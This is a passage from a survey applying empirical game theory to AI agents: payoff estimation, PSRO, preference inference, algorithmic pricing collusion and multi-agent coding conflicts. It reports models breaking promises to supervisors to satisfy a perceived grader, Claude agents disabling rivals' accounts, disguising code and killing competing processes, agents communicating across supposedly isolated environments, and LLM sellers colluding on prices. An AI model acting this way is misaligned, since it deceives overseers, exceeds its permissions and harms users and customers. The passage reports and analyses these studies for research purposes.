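An equilibrium of the estimated table is then a 0.4-equilibrium of the true one, in the table's payoff units. The estimate of an agent's current payoff may be 0.2 too high and that of its payoff from switching 0.2 too low, so its true gain from switching could be as much as 0.4. The estimates are still accurate enough to identify the pure equilibria here. If both agents yield or both push, either could gain 1 by switching, so errors of this size can't make either cell look like an equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium is less certain. The averages of 4 and 0 must be exact because they lie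 at the ends of the scale, but errors in the other two payoffs could move the estimated rate of yielding from 50% to anywhere between 40% and 60%.

Halving the error takes four times as many runs, which can require a lot of computing time. In one supply-chain competition that Wellman and colleagues describe, a single simulated game took seven hours of processor time. Analysts corrected each result for the agents' luck with customer demand, which reduced the number of games they needed by up to half.

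The bound covers only policies that were run. In the mixed equilibrium each agent earns 2, but a new version of B that secretly read A's branch before choosing would earn 2.5, a gain of 0.5 that exceeds the bound of 0.4. The bound also gives no guarantee if the simulator differs from the real repository. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that there is usually no strong theoretical link between an equilibrium among the tested strategies and one of the full game, so confidence has to come from experiments.

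### Training the missing strategies

Instead of guessing which strategies to add, an analyst can train them. Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2017, called *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policies against one another and fill in the table.
2. Solve the table to get a mix of policies for each player.
3. For each player, use reinforcement learning to train a new policy that does as well as possible against the others' mix.
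4. Add the new policies to the table.

Suppose the only policy at first in rock-paper-scissors is to play rock. Training against it produces paper. In the payoff table for rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next round of training produces scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can do better against it. If each new policy trained only against the latest one, as in simple self-play, training would keep cycling through paper, scissors and rock.

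Step 2 can use a mix of policies other than an equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues argued that policies trained against the exact equilibrium become too specialised, and one of their alternatives gives every earlier policy at least a small share of the mix. Wellman and colleagues report that nobody yet knows which rule is best for a given game.

A larger table can also be a worse guide than a smaller one. The numbers in this symmetric example from the survey are the row player's payoffs.

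| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **2** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **3** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **4** | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

If an analyst adds the strategies in numerical order, the equilibrium at each stage is for both players to use the newest one. With only strategy 1 in the table, a player could gain 3 by switching to strategy 4. With two strategies in the table, the gain would be 4, and with three it would be 5. It drops to zero only when strategy 4 is added. PSRO would add strategy 4 right after strategy 1 if training found it, because it is the best response to strategy 1. But failing to find a better policy doesn't prove that none exists. For example, KataGo's ordinary self-play never prepared it for the ring attack that a dedicated adversary later discovered.

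Most empirical games are tables, which don't show the order of moves. Konicki and colleagues instead estimate a game tree, in which a branch can stand for a whole trained policy. Step 2 can then use a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which requires every move to be optimal given the player's beliefs but restricts beliefs after unexpected moves less than a sequential equilibrium does. In games based on the card game Goofspiel, using this equilibrium mostly led to a good model faster than using an ordinary Nash equilibrium, though over only five trials. In a bargaining game, neither was clearly better over 25 trials.

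Konicki and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much information stays hidden. In every round of the card game, one player cannot see the other's current move, whereas in the bargaining game the hidden information often comes out early. Coding agents that work on private branches until they merge are more like players in the card game, so modelling their beliefs may be worth the extra computation.

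### Three candidates for the payoffs

The scores so far have come from the simulator, so somebody had to choose a scoring rule. A trained agent's payoffs could come from the reward used in its training, its principal's instructions, or preferences that an analyst infers from its behaviour.

Suppose training rewarded agent A for the share of its own tests that passed. Its principal now tells it to get as much of its own design merged as possible without ever overwriting the other team's work. The four outcomes rank differently under the reward than under the instruction.

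| Outcome | Rank by training reward | Rank by instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **A pushes, B yields** | 1 | 3 |
| **Both yield** | 2 | 1 |
| **A yields, B pushes** | 3 | 2 |
| **Both push** | 4 | 4 |

If the reward gives A's payoffs, A's best response is to yield when B pushes and push when B yields, as in the original game. If the instruction gives them, A's best response is to yield whether B pushes or yields. But if B pushed in every recorded run, both payoff rankings predict that A yields.

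The analyst therefore needs runs in which B yields. Suppose A pushes in half of them, which fits neither ranking. Taken at face value, this rate means A is indifferent between pushing alone and both agents yielding, so the third candidate differs from the other two.

### What behaviour leaves open

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. Usually, many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so researchers have to add assumptions to get a useful answer.

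*Inverse game theory* infers the payoffs of several agents at once, usually by assuming that their behaviour is rational or in equilibrium. Suppose an analyst knows that the two coding agents are in a mixed equilibrium and sees B yield with probability $q$. Let $g$ be what A gains by pushing when B yields, and $\ell$ what A loses by pushing when B pushes. A is willing to randomise only if

$$q\,g=(1-q)\,\ell.$$

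If B yields half the time, then $g=\ell$. We infer this from B's behaviour, not A's, and can infer nothing else about the size of A's payoffs from the data.

In particular, the analyst can't tell whether A wants B to yield. Adding 10 to both of A's payoffs when B pushes, so that A gets 11 by yielding and 10 by pushing, doesn't change any best response or equilibrium. But A now does much better when B pushes, and mutual yielding, which looked like a reasonable compromise, becomes A's worst outcome. An experiment in which A moves first and B sees its choice would distinguish the two cases. With the original payoffs, A would push, B would yield and A would get 4. With the new ones, A would yield, because B would then push and A would get 11.

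Agents also make mistakes, and mistakes can look like preferences. Suppose A pushes 73% of the time when B yields, where pushing gives A 1 more and B 2 less. Under the rule used earlier for the stag hunters, where the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{u/\tau}$, two explanations predict this rate. A could be selfish with a noise level $\tau$ of 1, or it could give B's payoff a quarter of the weight of its own and have a noise level of 1/2. Their predictions differ when B pushes, because yielding then gives A 1 and B 4, while pushing gives both nothing. The selfish agent would yield 73% of the time and the considerate one 98% of the time.

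*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a single set of preferences to a language model's answers on fifteen choice tests, because no single test can identify all the preferences. The fit allows for noise and occasional random answers. The paper then compares the fitted preferences with those inferred from the model's play in games.

### Do language models have stable preferences?

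These methods assume that the agent has preferences to find. The best-known evidence that language models do comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a statistical model in which the value of an outcome $x$ varies randomly with mean $m_x$ and variance $v_x$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then $\Phi(d/s)$, where $d=m_x-m_y$, $s^2=v_x+v_y$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal means give a probability of 50%, and it approaches 100% as $m_x$ rises further above $m_y$. The statistical model would fit badly if a language model had no consistent ranking.

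The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, whereas coin tosses would produce cycles 25% of the time. The rankings also partly predicted answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. On such questions, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

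A consistent ranking of 500 fixed sentences might not extend to new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of these outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with the same 30 other statements. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed this test in 41% of cases when it answered immediately and 59% when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74%, so coherence did not always increase with size.

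The test is strict because one dip anywhere among the seven versions counts as a failure, and with 20 answers per comparison, a single changed answer can cause a dip. Language models also wrote and checked most of the versions. But the large improvement from reasoning suggests that a payoff function fitted to a model's quick answers may not describe what the same model does when it reasons before acting.

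The answers that models are allowed to give also matter. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models say that they had no preference or that the choice depended on something else. When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave one of these two answers between 48% and 100% of the time. A payoff function can represent indifference by giving two outcomes the same number, but "it depends" is harder to represent because it implies that the description of the outcome left out something relevant.

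Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first reproduced the consistent rankings in seven models. They then set writing and translation tasks as competitions and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Judges that couldn't see the promised outcome preferred entries written for highly ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were simply urged to make an effort, judges preferred the resulting entries 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better.

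The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and an agent can prefer some outcomes without working harder for them. The result is therefore weaker evidence about whether a coding agent will choose Push or Yield than about how well it will write the code. Still, it means that an analyst can't use numbers from a questionnaire as payoffs in a different task without checking that they predict behaviour there.

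### Agents that side with their grader

The training reward might be a better candidate for the payoff function of a model that has had a lot of reinforcement learning. Such a model could learn to pursue whatever its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, appears to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, this model behaves exactly like one that pursues the developer's aims.

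In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

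The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3, an older model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations that measured only neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the late version also followed the grader's preferences more than the early version did on average, though the evidence was mixed on some tasks.

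A coding agent like the late version might push if it believed its grader counted merged changes, and yield if it believed the grader penalised conflicts, even if its developer wanted the same thing in both cases. Its payoffs would depend on its belief about how it is being scored. An analyst could make that belief part of the agent's type in a Bayesian game, but would need to know how the belief changes between training, testing and deployment.

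Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the extra training on documents may have changed more than the intended belief. Unlike released models, the versions they studied had not gone through safety training. The experiment is mainly useful to game models for its method, because an analyst who can change an agent's beliefs can distinguish between payoffs that look the same under ordinary observation.

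### Turning dialogue into a game

Even if the payoffs are known, a conversation has no fixed list of moves. *States as Strings as Strategies* (2024), by Ian Gemp and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to supply one. Each player chooses an instruction for a language model, such as the tone of the next message, and the model writes the message. The text so far is the state, the model's random choice of words acts as a chance move, and a language model scores the finished conversation for each player. Standard algorithms, including counterfactual regret minimisation and PSRO, can then work on the resulting game. The examples include scheduling a meeting, trading fruit and debating.

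Such a game can show which tone to use under a given scoring rule, but not what the speakers want. It also has no branch for a move outside the list, such as an offer to swap tasks when the list contains only tones of voice.

In 2025, Shilong Deng, Yongzhao Wang and Rahul Savani presented a system that turns written descriptions of games into game trees. A language model first works out which moves the players can't see, and so which nodes belong in the same information set. It then writes code for the whole tree and corrects errors in it, after which ordinary game-solving software can compute the equilibria. This worked better than asking for the tree in one step. However, the descriptions they used state each game's rules and payoffs. Two developers' messages about a shared function would rarely say how much each would lose in a conflict, so a language model would have to guess the numbers.

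### When the agents keep changing

A fixed model of these agents can quickly go out of date. If A's developer retrains it, A's strategies in the table no longer exist, and the analyst must rerun all of A's matches. A new system prompt can have the same effect without any training. If each player has five models with ten prompts each, the table has 50 policies per player and 2,500 cells. To keep all 5,000 estimates within 0.2 with 99.9% probability, the analyst needs about 3,200 runs per cell. That is not many more than the 2,000 per cell for the small table, but the total is now about eight million runs.

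Agents can also do things that the table doesn't list. A coding agent could open a separate branch, split the function in two or ask the other team's developer to decide. The analyst could add each of these as a new strategy, but only after thinking of it or seeing an agent do it.

A rough model can still help someone design rules, because design often requires less precision than prediction. Wellman and colleagues describe a trading competition in which agents ran simulated computer manufacturers and bought far too many parts. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and colleagues estimated a separate game for each of several storage costs. Higher costs reduced the buying, but no cost they considered reasonable was enough to stop the overbuying. The organisers could learn that they needed a different remedy, even if the estimated payoffs were somewhat wrong.

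The repository's owner is in a similar position. A's best outcome under the training reward differs from its best outcome under the principal's instruction, but a collision is the worst outcome under both. A lock that lets only one agent change the function at a time would so help A under either ranking whenever the agents would otherwise have collided. The owner would still need to rerun the agents with the lock in place, because retrained agents might learn to claim it early and keep it.

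## Observations of agents in markets and shared software

Outside the laboratory, an analyst sees what agents did and must choose a game that fits their behavior. Pricing is the easiest case, because a seller's payoff is roughly its profit and researchers can compare simulated sellers with real ones. Shared software is harder, because the payoffs are unknown.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

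Pricing programs might keep prices high even if their owners never agree to it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tests this in a simulated market where two sellers of similar products repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each unit costs 1 to supply. In the one-shot equilibrium, both sellers charge 1.473 and earn 0.223 per period. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.925 and earn 0.337 per period from each.

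The incentives are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If one seller charges 1.925, the other's best response is to charge about 1.66, which earns it 0.412 for that period. A threat to return to competitive prices forever can therefore sustain the monopoly price if the discount factor is at least

$$\frac{0.412-0.337}{0.412-0.223}\approx 0.40.$$

The sellers used Q-learning. Each could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so there were 225 states. After every period, a seller updated one of its 3,375 estimated Q-values, one for each combination of a state $s$ and a price $a$:

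$$Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Bigl[u+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Bigr],$$

where $u$ is the profit it just earned, $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, set at 0.95. The sellers began by choosing prices at random. The rate of random choices then shrank towards zero, and they increasingly charged whichever price had the highest estimate.

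Nearly all the simulations stabilized, usually after hundreds of thousands of periods. Final profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

High prices could just mean that the sellers had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues looked for signs that the sellers were pricing strategically. Profits fell close to the competitive level when the sellers had no memory, and to 16% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level when the discount factor was 0.35. After the sellers had finished learning, the researchers also forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the total profit of the seller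 that made it.

### Punishment or a by-product of learning?

Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts. If so, the high prices would be an equilibrium of the repeated game, one of the many that the folk theorem allows. But the sellers may instead have stopped experimenting before they discovered profitable price cuts. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that economists call collusion "genuine" if punishment sustains it and "spurious" if the programs merely fail to find a profitable cut.

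Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and reproduced the response to a forced price cut. They then ran further tests with learning switched off:

- When they forced a seller to *raise* its price, its rival usually responded with a price cut, just as it did after an undercut.
- In 89% of pairs, prices returned to the same place from every one of the 225 states.
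- When they paired sellers from different training runs, the average price fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly prices to 13%.
- When they computed each seller's best response to its frozen partner, it earned 17.5% more on average than the seller's own strategy.

Most of these results are compatible with genuine punishment. A punishment strategy may respond to any departure from the agreed prices, and a forgiving one will eventually return to them from any starting point. Strangers might also fail to cooperate because they learned different conventions, just as two equilibrium strategies for the repository game can conflict.

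The best-response test is much more damaging because it shows that almost none of the pairs were in equilibrium. The learned reaction makes a single price cut unprofitable, but a longer plan that exploits gaps in the rival's table can still be profitable.

This seems to conflict with the 2020 study, in which both sellers were best-responding at the prices they charged in about half of the runs at one representative setting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier test checked only one-step changes. They also trained five pairs until their strategies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, and the best response still earned 10.4% more. Five pairs is a small sample, but the result supports explaining the behaviour as a by-product of learning rather than as equilibrium punishment. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, a separate reply to other critics, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues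 maintained that sellers that explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

Customers pay the same high prices in either case. The explanation matters for remedies because replacing or retraining one seller could end a pattern that exists only between two particular programs. An analyst with access to the programs can test which explanation is right, but a record of market prices won't show how a seller would have responded to a price cut that nobody made.

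### Petrol stations in Germany and Sweden

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in a short article with the same title. The team measured how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures fell within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

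Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, so a simple comparison of margins could mislead. The researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. This isolates the software's effect only if the brand's decision affects a station's margin in no other way. This would not hold if a brand changed its whole pricing policy at the same time.

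Adoption raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. In an earlier working paper, Assad and the same team estimated the overall increase at 9% and the increase in two-station markets where both adopted at 28%.

Once all the stations in a market had adopted pricing software, they became quicker to match a competitor's price cut but no quicker to match a price rise. That looks like punishment, but a simple rule to match any lower price would produce the same pattern. The learning process in Calvano's simulations is an unlikely explanation, because at one typical setting the sellers needed 850,000 periods to settle, which would take a station more than 230 years at ten price changes a day.

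*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses detailed data on which Swedish stations used which algorithm and when. Only a handful used AI, and their margins were somewhat lower on average. This is consistent with the German result, because so few adopters would rarely have competed only with one another, but it shows that the effect of AI pricing depends on the market.

### Language models as sellers

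Language models can set prices without a long period of trial and error. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents into a market like Calvano's for 300 periods. The agents saw up to 100 periods of prices and their own results, and wrote notes for their next decision. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest colluding or punishing. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the researchers later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

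One pricing experiment compared two prompts over 21 runs each. The first repeated that profit was the priority, and the second mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits near the monopoly level.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to early points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. The notes affect prices, but avoiding price wars is probably only part of the explanation, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

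The agents also tended to follow each other's prices. Under the profit-focused prompt, a price cut of 1 by one agent was associated with a cut of about 0.10 by the other in the next period. Fish and colleagues regard this as consistent with reward and punishment, but the pattern doesn't show that cutting the price would have been unprofitable. They can restart a run from any point, so they could test this by forcing one agent to cut its price and comparing its later profits with those in the original run.

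In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether prices stay high when sellers differ. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and used instructions to control how patient the agents were.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two patient agents** | 22% |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 10% |
| **One with more market data than the other** | 7% |
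| **One language model, one Q-learner** | 2–8% |
| **One larger and one smaller model, both patient** | 21% |
| **Three patient agents** | 36% |
| **Four patient agents** | 11% |
| **Five patient agents** | 3% |

The effects of patience and data fit the theory of repeated games, in which sellers can keep prices high only if they care about future profits and can detect price cuts. Prices rose with three sellers, contrary to the usual expectation that more competition lowers them.

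The software around a model can affect its behaviour as much as its competitors do. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied markets for identical products, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers and the competitive price is close to cost. Agents that chose a price every period from the full price history could keep prices high, but agents that periodically chose a probability distribution over prices, based on summaries of their own profits, moved towards the competitive price. An analyst could not have predicted this difference from the payoffs alone.

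Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar pricing game with three to eight Claude agents. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. Competing sellers with the same costs would also charge similar prices.

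### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic also ran an experiment that resembles the repository game. Three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same Python backend (the part of a program that runs on a server) in a different language. None initially knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested.

The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, disguised their own code as another agent's and wrote scripts that kept shutting down competing programs. In some runs, one agent won by locking the others out, and in other runs all but one gave up. Some groups worked out that their instructions conflicted, and they apologised, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to intervene.

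The outcome depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But the more capable Mythos agents weren't always less aggressive. In some runs they locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so counting only final outcomes makes them look more peaceful than they were.

The repository game captures part of this. If all the agents keep replacing one another's work, nobody gets a usable backend, just as nobody gains when both coding agents push. A lockout resembles the equilibrium in which one pushes and the other yields. However, the payoff of 3 for mutual yielding has no obvious counterpart, because the backend can't be rewritten entirely in three languages at once. If only its instructions count, an agent gains nothing from a truce that leaves the work unfinished. The Mythos 5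 agents may have made truces because they cared about the harm they were doing, expected their users to prefer a human decision, or concluded that they couldn't win. The number of truces doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The table also assumes that the players know they are in a game. Each Claude agent started with what appeared to be a solo task and had to discover that it had opponents. The subjective influence diagrams described earlier can represent this, because they allow an agent to be certain that it is in a different game from the real one. But the modeller must still list the possible actions, and one who listed only Push and Yield would have missed disabling accounts and disguising code. Adding these actions afterwards makes the model fit this episode but doesn't show that it could predict the next one.

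In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents made their own rules by agreeing to hold a performance contest between the three languages. The losers gave up their users' goals and let the winner take over. The contest worked like the coin toss in the repository, since a loser that kept fighting could expect only more conflict. But the contest wasn't neutral, because the agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for criteria that would seem fair and still favour Rust. A model of these episodes would need an earlier game in which the agents bargain over the rules.

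### When the analyst has the wrong game

An analyst can also misjudge which agents can communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a finding by the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in supposedly isolated environments had been communicating with each other. A model that treated them as independent players would have had the wrong information structure, even if its payoffs were right.

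Incidents like this have real consequences, which most laboratory games lack. But they have no control group, so nobody knows what the same agents would have done if they had really been isolated. Outsiders also depend on the developer for access. According to the opening of the METR report, reposted by beSpacific (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which could redact what they published.

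Published cases are also a poor guide to how often agents come into conflict. Suppose 2% of encounters between agents lead to conflict, and people report half of the conflicts but only one in 1,000 peaceful encounters. Out of 1,000 encounters, they would report about ten conflicts and one peaceful case, so conflict would appear to be the normal outcome. Developers could correct for this by publishing results from a random sample of all encounters.
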